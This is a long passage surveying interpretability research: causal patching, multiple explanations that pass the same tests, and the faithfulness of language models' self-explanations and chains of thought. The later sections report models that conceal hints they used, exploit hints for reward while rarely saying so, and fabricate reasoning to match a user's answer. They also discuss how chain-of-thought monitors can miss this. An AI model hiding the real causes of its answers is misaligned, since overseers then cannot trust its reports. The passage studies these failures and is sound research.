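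A neural network is easier to study than a patient who has taken a drug, because the experimenter can run the same prompt again and change only the chosen activation, while nobody can observe what would have happened to the patient without the drug. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that measurements in interpretability are exact and experiments are perfectly repeatable. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Part of the difficulty is that the researcher must say what stays fixed when the activation changes.

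The effect of removing the name movers from GPT-2 small depends on whether later heads can respond. If the other heads keep their values from the original run, removing the name movers' direct contribution sharply reduces the model's preference for "Mary". If the later heads respond to the change, the backup heads take over and the logit difference falls by only 5%. Both results are correct, but the first describes what the name movers contributed to the original run, while the second describes what the model would do without them. Someone who wanted to disable the behaviour would need the second.

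Showing that a component can produce an effect does not show that the effect depends on it. Joshi and colleagues note that activation patching shows that an intervention is *sufficient* to shift the output, while a claim to have found "the mechanism" suggests that the component is also *necessary* and unique. They endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's (2024) recommendation to patch in both directions. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong answer tests whether it can restore the behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour breaks.

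But necessity can be too strict a requirement. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a mechanism may be important even if the model could give the same answer without it, particularly when several mechanisms contribute in parallel, as they often do. In the Dallas case, the model might still have answered "Austin" through the shortcut if the Texas step had failed. Even so, the Texas step was part of the computation, so an explanation that omitted it would be less faithful.

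Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction for *steering*, in which researchers add a direction to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. If adding more of the direction produces more refusals, researchers can control refusal, but they have not shown that the model has an internal variable for it. The direction may mix several concepts or exploit a route that the model doesn't normally use. The evidence would be stronger if the direction also worked on other kinds of prompt, affected little else, and combined with the rest of the computation as an algorithm predicts. The swap from Texas to California is evidence of that last kind, since the model combined the new state with the request for a capital and gave the new state's capital. But a different account of the same features might have predicted "Sacramento" just as well.

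## Several explanations that pass the same tests, 2023 to 2026

If two accounts of a network predict the same result of an intervention, observing that result supports both. This problem is more serious when more accounts fit, and researchers can count them in a small enough network.

### Exclusive-or computed in two ways

*Exclusive-or* takes two true-or-false inputs, a and b, and is true when exactly one of them is true. One algorithm computes it as (a or b) and not (a and b), and another as (a and not b) or (b and not a). The intermediate values are as follows, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

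| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms agree on all four possible inputs, so nobody can tell from a network's outputs which one it uses. An interchange intervention can distinguish them. Suppose the base input is a = 1, b = 0 and the source input is a = 0, b = 1. The first algorithm has the same intermediate values for both inputs, so copying either value from source to base leaves the output at 1. In the second algorithm, copying "a and not b" changes that value from 1 to 0, and the output becomes 0.

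A researcher running this test on a network must first decide which activations hold the intermediate values, and even a single unit can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a unit's activation is 2a + b, which is 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four rows of the table. If every activation above 0.5 counts as true, the unit computes "a or b". With a cut-off of 2.5 it computes "a and b", and with 1.5 it copies a.

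Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, so that the gates fitted together and matched the activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total, without counting a swap of the labels 0 and 1 as a new reading.

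The second search started from two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for groups of units that could hold their intermediate values. It found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. An interchange intervention can rule out an algorithm for one group of units, but here each algorithm passed on its own groups.

The 159 mappings from the second search are the more serious problem because they passed the interventions. The readings in the first search only had to match the activations on ordinary inputs, so they are correspondences, and some of the 85 circuits may contain smaller ones.

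As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding more than four gates did not reduce them significantly further. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so these counts may overstate the problem for them. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

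### Patching through a dormant path

A language model has too many possible sites to list, so researchers search for one by training. *Distributed alignment search*, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, adjusts a direction in activation space until swaps along it produce the outputs an algorithm predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swaps along such a direction can change the output through a path the model does not normally use.

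The geometry needs only two dimensions. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between inputs, but later layers ignore it, so it is *disconnected*. Later layers do read the second, but it is 0 for every input, so it is *dormant*. Let the base activation be (−1, 0) and the source activation (1, 0). To patch along a direction v of length 1, the experimenter computes

patched = base + (v · source − v · base)v

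If v points along the first number, the result is (1, 0), and the output doesn't change because later layers ignore that number. If v points along the second, nothing changes, because both activations have a 0 there. If v is the diagonal between them, (1, 1)/√2, then v · source is 1/√2 and v · base is −1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The output now changes, because the difference between the inputs in the disconnected first number has set the dormant second number to 1, a value that no input produces.

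Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They trained two directions to carry the position of the names. One was in an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, a layer to which Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role. The other was in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score of 0% means no change, and a score above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

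| Site | Direction found by training | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation at that site |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. After replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, the researchers still found a direction with an effect stronger than 46.7%, so its existence can't depend on what the layer has learned. They expect such directions to be common. The layer reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, which leaves at least 2,304 independent directions that cannot affect its output.

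In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may have a disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper as their example. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Unit h₃ carries the signal, while h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is always 0. Patching h₃ from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives an output of 5, but so does patching along the sum of h₁ and h₂. Makelov and colleagues would test a direction by dropping the part that doesn't affect the output and patching along the rest. For h₃, this leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching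 along it gives only 1.8, so the test apparently rejects the unit that carries the signal.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than 1. The formula for a patch requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their case, but this result weakens it. The test still does badly, because the rescaled version also gives 5 for the sum of h₁ and h₂, so it can't tell the two directions apart in this network.

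Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. The direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A change in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% on Makelov and colleagues' scale, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the scale by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a single component can matter without being able to reverse it. They also reported the effect in experiments that made a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each of those directions was trained on one pair of facts, so it had to match only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer".

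The two groups agree about where GPT-2 small holds the position of the names. Wu and colleagues' own search reached an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The groups differ over what to call a direction that works by creating an activation the model never has on ordinary inputs. Patching along such a direction shows what the model would do in that state, which is useful for controlling it, but is poor evidence of how the model reached its original answer.

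Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction depends on which parts of a network count as real units. Rotating the three axes of the toy network makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They also say the MLP layer could contain two meaningful signals that cancel each other out, though they think it unlikely that every such layer does.

### Scores that depend on what replaces the rest

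Researchers have a lot of freedom when they search for a direction, and seem to have much less when they score a finished circuit, since its components are fixed. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using the indirect-object circuit, which had reproduced 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference.

Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with an average over other sentences. A researcher could instead use a value from one other sentence, replace individual connections rather than whole heads, or replace values at every position in the text. These choices moved the score above 100% in some cases and below 0% in others. The version with individual connections at specific positions best represents the original hypothesis, and its median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues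 compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

Even the order of averaging and calculating percentages affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and calculating the percentages first gave substantially higher scores. A few single sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, so the errors that cancel out in an average can be enormous.

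The order of averaging is arbitrary, but the choice of replacement value partly determines what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with tiny Transformers whose weights are compiled from known programs. One of these models outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. Replacing the connection's value with one from another text therefore changes nothing, which leaves the connection out of the circuit, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection part of the circuit. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss the true circuit in this model, but they recovered it perfectly once the search used the same replacement values as the definition of the true circuit.

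For the indirect-object task, setting activations outside the circuit to zero would require the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that part and tests only the choice between names. A score of 87% is therefore incomplete without the replacement method, and two different circuits may each be right for a different question.

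### Alignment maps without limits

Causal abstraction avoids some of these choices by testing an algorithm through swaps. Its definition requires an alignment map but doesn't limit the map's complexity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under some further assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an exact abstraction of every network that solves the task if any reversible map is allowed.

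Sutter and colleagues' result requires the possible inputs to be countable, as sentences are. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct and, for each possible output, have some activation that would produce it. The network must also have enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. The result covers swaps that use values some input can produce, as researchers' swaps normally do. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions about distinct inputs and possible outputs can fail in some settings, but consider both reasonable approximations for language models.

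Those two assumptions suggest how a map could succeed. Because the activation identifies the input, the map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's intermediate values itself. After a swap, it must produce an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. For exclusive-or, such a map could support either algorithm. A swap might make "a and not b" and "b and not a" both true, which no input does, but the map could assign that state to any spare activation that produces a 1.

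An ordinary patch is evidence about a network because the network's later layers determine the result. With an unrestricted map, the map may do much of the algorithm's computation, while the network only stores the input and turns a chosen activation into an output. A perfect score then shows that the algorithm matches the network and the map together. This is again a correspondence, the lowest rung of the causal ladder, even though the researcher intervened to measure it.

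The same problem had arisen with probes, which can learn a task that the model doesn't perform. Pimentel took part in the debate over how powerful a probe should be and also co-wrote the new proof. The paper presenting the proof describes that debate as unresolved.

Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it. In one task, the network had to judge whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the accuracy of two proposed algorithms fell sharply in the network's third layer, which would normally suggest that this layer no longer encoded the algorithms' variables. With non-linear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex map still exceeded 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

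They repeated the experiment on the indirect-object task with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm first works out whether the giver is the first or second person named, then chooses the other person. Non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. Only experiments support these results, because the proof assumes a network that solves the task, and an untrained one does not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* later called for this comparison with random weights.

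However, an algorithm that begins by copying the first item stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. In the indirect-object task, a map trained on one set of names had low accuracy on new names. This suggests that these maps were partly memorising, which a test on new names could reveal.

### Narrowing the choice

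An obvious response is to allow only simple maps. The Pythia experiments support this. As the largest model learned the indirect-object task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, while a complex map was almost perfect from the start. The architecture also supports it, since some parts of a Transformer read activations almost linearly. Makelov and colleagues rely on this when they calculate which direction the name movers respond to.

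Some features do not seem to be linear, and a linear map could miss them. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but say they cannot formally justify the preference. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on its own task. Simple maps don't guarantee a single explanation either. Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction was linear and one-dimensional, and they had evaluated it on new names, objects and sentence templates. Limiting the map and testing on new inputs can remove explanations that would fit any network, but several others may remain.

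Another response is to accept this and claim only what all the remaining explanations have in common, because a claim that several methods support is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. In the indirect-object task, the explanations share a good deal. Wang and colleagues' patches, Makelov and colleagues' directions and Wu and colleagues' search all indicate that information about the names' positions passes through the residual stream just before the name movers.

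Nobody has a complete list of the explanations that pass the tests for a large model. Researchers can report what the explanations they tried have in common, but another that passes may not share those features. The explanations also have less in common as the permitted maps become more complex. If every algorithm for a task passes, the explanations are certain to share only the behaviour that the researcher set out to explain.

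Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains exactly one "ur-explanation", the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it learned, which is a reason to keep looking for a single answer. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this account. On their view, when several explanations pass the same tests, the tests are too weak, and there is still one right answer. They are also interested mainly in how a model generalises to new data. Exclusive-or has only four clean inputs, so it offers far less opportunity than language does to separate explanations by their predictions about new inputs.

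The network performs one series of multiplications and additions, but that series can fit more than one algorithm, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi place faithfulness at the level of algorithms. The unit whose activation is 2a + b separates the cases where "a or b" is true from those where it is false, and does the same for "a and b". How later layers use the unit may support one reading, but Méloux and colleagues found networks in which tests of that use supported several. Even if there is a unique ur-explanation, researchers still need a test that identifies it.

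The remaining response is to stop requiring a unique explanation and judge interpretability by whether it helps with a task. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic stance, which accepts an explanation as good enough if it lets people predict or control the model. On this view, a team that wants to detect personal information in text doesn't have to choose among thousands of circuits that would all give the same warnings. Pragmatic interpretability, the movement behind the case for using probes as alarms, became a programme in late 2025.

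Success at a task is still easy to misread. Makelov and colleagues show that engineers can edit an MLP layer's weights to change a fact the model states, whether or not the layer stored that fact. The edit is good enough for someone who only wants the new answer, but it does not show where the fact was stored. Makelov and colleagues cite other studies in which editing one fact often failed to change others that logically depend on it. Control alone is also a weak standard, because Sutter and colleagues' maps gave them perfect control over the answers of untrained models. A pragmatist could fairly reply that such control is useless, since a few lines of ordinary code would do the same job. The test therefore has to compare the method with simpler ones and include the conditions in which people will rely on the result.

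Some tasks require knowing which algorithm a network uses. Suppose an engineer wants to predict how an exclusive-or network will behave if one part fails and always gives 0. If the network uses the first algorithm and the part computes "a and b", the output will be wrong only when both inputs are 1. If the network uses the second algorithm and the part computes "a and not b", the output will be wrong only when a is 1 and b is 0. The engineer can't tell which error to expect from the working network's outputs, because both algorithms predict them perfectly.

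## Models' explanations of themselves, 2022 to 2026

Unlike an exclusive-or network, a language model can be asked which algorithm it uses. The reply is a *self-explanation*, text in which a model gives reasons for its own answer. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It became a standard technique in 2022, after Wei and colleagues showed that models solve more problems when they write out the steps. Both kinds of text are easy to obtain and read, and they often sound like a faithful account of the computation.

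### What training rewards

A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of a passage, training minimises the sum over t of

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually came next. Where a passage contains the question "How did you get that?", the next tokens are usually a person's account of a person's working. No term in the sum compares an explanation with the model's activations.

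Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, say self-explanations are persuasive partly because models are trained on a huge amount of human text. They also point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. These people can judge whether a reply is clear and sensible, but they can't see how the model computed its answer. They may well prefer an explanation that describes a familiar method to one that describes a strange method, regardless of which method the model used.

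Reasoning models go through a further stage of training, in which they write long chains of thought and are rewarded for correct final answers. This favours text that helps the model reach the right answer, but does not directly reward text for being complete or even readable. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed languages in its reasoning after being trained this way without first imitating written examples.

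An explanation can be accurate even if nobody has checked it, but its fluency is poor evidence of accuracy because most of the training behind models' explanations of themselves selects for fluency. Šekrst and Geld find the same problem in natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. Training matches the text to a process, and people then treat it as a report on that process.

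### How people explain their own choices

People also misreport the causes of their behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They gave reasons such as the quality of the material. When the researchers asked whether the position had mattered, almost all the shoppers denied it.

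In studies of *choice blindness*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used a conjuring trick to give them the photograph they had not chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many explained a choice they had not made. Such an explanation is a *confabulation*, a fluent but false statement about a process or its contents that its source does not recognise as false.

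Neither result shows that people are always wrong about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people's reports are often correct when the real cause is conspicuous and expected, though an onlooker might then guess it equally well. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people who think aloud during a task can accurately report what they are attending to, and that unreliable reports mostly occur when people have to infer causes afterwards. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) points out that some human explanations are meant to convince others rather than to give the true causes of a decision.

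### Adding 36 and 59

Checking a model's explanation of itself requires independent evidence of what the model did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a case in which researchers had such evidence. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then traced how it reached its answer, 95, using the same kind of attribution graph that had shown the model's steps from Dallas to Austin.

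The graph contained two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the result. Features for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other dealt with the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to features for a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

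The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced the sum within this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the different wording had not made Haiku switch to the school method.

All three kinds of reading appear in this case. The correspondence is between individual features and properties of the sums. The researchers ran the model on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. The plots showed that one feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The same feature was active when the model had to predict the end time of a measurement in an astronomical table. That measurement began at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

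The plausible explanation is the one about carrying the 1. Most readers learned that method at school, and it gives the right answer.

The two-path account has the best claim to be faithful, because interventions support part of it. In one prompt, the model had to complete the year in a journal citation, which is the sum of the volume number, 36, and the year before the journal was founded, 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which is the change in the last digit that the account implies. Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, so the account may leave out other contributions to the answer of 95.

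Anthropic suggests that Haiku learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide. Training thus produced two separate skills, and nothing required Haiku's explanations to describe how it calculates. A more charitable reading is that "How did you get that?" is also a request for a justification. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 might justify it by adding up eight sevens.

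A model that gives one wrong report about itself may still be able to give correct ones. While a Transformer writes an explanation, its attention heads can read activations from the positions where it worked out the answer, so some of the necessary information is available. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) claims that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, which is too strong as a general statement about Transformers. Whether models use the available information when they explain themselves remains an open question.

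Conversation alone cannot separate introspection from confabulation, so *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests for introspection by adding the representation of a known concept to a model's activations and checking whether this affects what the model reports about its own state. The paper finds that models can sometimes notice the addition and name the concept. Anthropic also presents evidence that a small collection of patterns inside Claude plays a special role, comparable to the part of human brain activity that people can describe and reason with. If so, we would expect some self-reports to be accurate and others, such as the one about carrying, to be reconstructions.

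### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model reads its earlier text as it continues, so the written steps can be part of the computation. Anthropic's researchers found a case in which they were. When Haiku wrote out its reasoning to find the square root of 0.64, the graph contained features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64.

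In another problem, Haiku had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot readily calculate. The user said in the prompt that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. According to the graph, it got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's reasoning led to the new one instead. In the square root problem, a wrong suggestion did not change the final answer.

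Tracing a single answer in this way takes hours. Most researchers have instead changed the model's input or its written reasoning and observed the effect on the answer.

### Biased prompts

Turpin and colleagues (2023) changed prompts in ways that should not affect the answer and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the change. In one version, they reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always first, and in another, they included a suggested answer in the prompt. Models shifted towards the answer that the change favoured, and their reasoning supported the new answer without mentioning the change.

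Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this kind of test with a question about whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player of Silva's skill could take one. With the options swapped so that B was "implausible", the model chose B again and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, and that Silva is a midfielder. Each explanation makes some sense by itself, but the model never mentioned that the order of the options affected its answer.

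The test changes the input, so it can show that the added material influenced the answer, and therefore that the explanation left out a cause. It does not show that the rest of the explanation was false, since a model may be influenced both by a hint and by the facts it cites. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so a single changed answer may be due to chance.

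*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether the unfaithful reasoning seen under biased prompts also occurs with naturally worded prompts that contain no planted bias. It found that some models justified answers without disclosing a systematic bias behind them, and some solved problems by plainly illogical shortcuts. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but still showed both faults.

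### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the model's written reasoning. If a model's answer is fixed before it writes the reasoning, removing the reasoning should not change it. They cut each chain of thought short after each sentence in turn, had the model answer from what was left, and counted how often the answer matched the original. In a second test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

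In one of their questions, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 0.30 × 0.24, or 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The written steps evidently affected its answer.

The researchers used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The last two columns below show approximately how often the answer changed, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over the places where they cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

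| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Change after cutting | Change after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Completing a text | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On algebra questions, the model's answer with full reasoning differed from its answer without reasoning more than 60% of the time. On the three sets of elementary science questions, the answers differed less than 10% of the time, because the model could already answer most of those questions without reasoning. On most tasks, larger and more capable models also depended less on their reasoning. Gains in accuracy did not reliably show how much a model depended on its reasoning. On the logic questions, reasoning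 changed many answers but improved the score by only one percentage point.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning improved accuracy through something other than its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words.

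These tests measure whether an answer depends on the reasoning, which Lanham and colleagues distinguish from whether the reasoning is faithful. An explanation may correctly describe a decision that was already made, and reasoning may mislead even when the answer depends on it. In the cosine problem, if someone changed 0.8 to 0.6 and let Haiku continue, it might well answer 3 instead of 4. Haiku would pass the test even though its reasoning had concealed where the 0.8 came from.

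Splitting a question into smaller ones can make a model's final answer depend more on its written reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes methods in which the model answers the smaller questions before giving its final answer. Corrupting this reasoning changed the final answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought did.

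### Hints and reasoning models

Turpin, Lanham and their colleagues studied models that wrote a few sentences of reasoning. Later reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so they have far more room to mention what influenced their answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, the model's own earlier answer and an improperly obtained answer key. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

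*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which gives these figures, adds that Chen and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning to be longer on average than faithful reasoning. They also found that when reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged hints about their own earlier answers least often, at 35.5%. Young concludes that a model's family and training predict its acknowledgement rate better than its size does. The evidence for this is at most suggestive, because there are only 12 models and they differ in many ways at once.

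The rates also depend on how acknowledgements are identified. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints from a professor, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A difference of a few points between two models in such a test therefore means little.

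In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young separated the reasoning text from the final answer that a user would read, and searched each for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked". The shares are out of the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| | Answer contains a keyword | Answer contains none |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning contains a keyword | 32.4% | 55.4% |
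| Reasoning contains none | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the reasoning text mentioned a hint but the answer showed no sign of it. The share was 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Young suggests that this pattern is a by-product of training rather than deliberate deception.

However, counting keywords can overstate how often models acknowledge the hint. The keywords include "sequence" and "source", which could easily appear in the reasoning for a biology question without referring to the hint. The reasoning is also usually much longer than the answer, so it is more likely to contain a keyword. Some models may have chosen the suggested answer by mistake, without being influenced by the hint.

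For hints from a professor, the result depended heavily on how acknowledgment was measured. A keyword such as "professor" or "expert" appeared in at least one of the two texts in 97.6% of cases. When a language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the professor's influence, the rate was only 53.9%. Young warns that the two methods are not directly comparable, but part of the gap probably reflects a real difference between mentioning a hint and naming it as a cause. "The professor thinks it is B" mentions the hint but doesn't explain the answer, as "I chose B because the professor did" would.

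Reasoning text can be useful to an overseer even when it is incomplete. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought may be highly informative about dangerous behaviour without exactly matching the computation. The argument resembles the one for using probes as alarms, because a monitor can use a correspondence between what a model writes and what it does. If a model writes about a leaked answer key before using it, a program that searches for such remarks will catch it. The absence of such a remark is weaker evidence. The tested models often left out hints they had used, so an overseer who finds no mention of a hint cannot conclude that none played a part.

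### Predicting the model from its explanation

Tests with planted hints are designed to detect unfaithful explanations, but capable models may no longer be misled by the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this makes such tests unsuitable for the strongest models. They propose measuring how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, a property called *simulatability*.

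Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient's description and the first model's answer, and has to predict its answer for a similar patient. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If A₀ is its accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, then

simulatability gain = A₁ − A₀

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

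If the predictor is right about 72 of 100 similar patients without explanations and 80 with them, the gain is 8 percentage points. The explanations reduce the number of errors from 28 to 20, so the normalised gain is 8/28, or about 29%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, employees who leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas. Both cases in a pair were real entries in the dataset, and in most of the datasets they differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, on average across five predictors, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%). The conclusions were the same when the predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

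A persuasive text that had nothing to do with the model should not produce this result, and general knowledge about heart disease probably doesn't account for all of it. Mayne and colleagues also had other models explain the same answers, and those explanations helped the predictors less, even when they came from stronger models. They take this as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A simpler possibility is that a model's explanations and decisions reflect the same general tendencies. A model that weights age heavily may also tend to write about age, without observing what it did in a particular case.

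The average includes some bad failures. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were *highly misleading*, meaning that all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, although its stated principle would have kept the car going straight.

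This example, which looks like a hidden preference about sex, was not typical. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be misleading if the second case had a different level of education, while a change of sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues think most failures happen because it is hard to put into words how the most relevant features combine, not because of an attempt to hide bias.

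### Is a predictive explanation faithful?

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model. But an explanation can help with prediction without being faithful. If the X-ray network came with the explanation "the output follows the shadow", an observer could use it to predict 95% of the outputs correctly at the first hospital. Guessing would get 50% right, so the explanation would add 45 of a possible 50 percentage points, a normalised gain of 90%, even though it gives the wrong cause.

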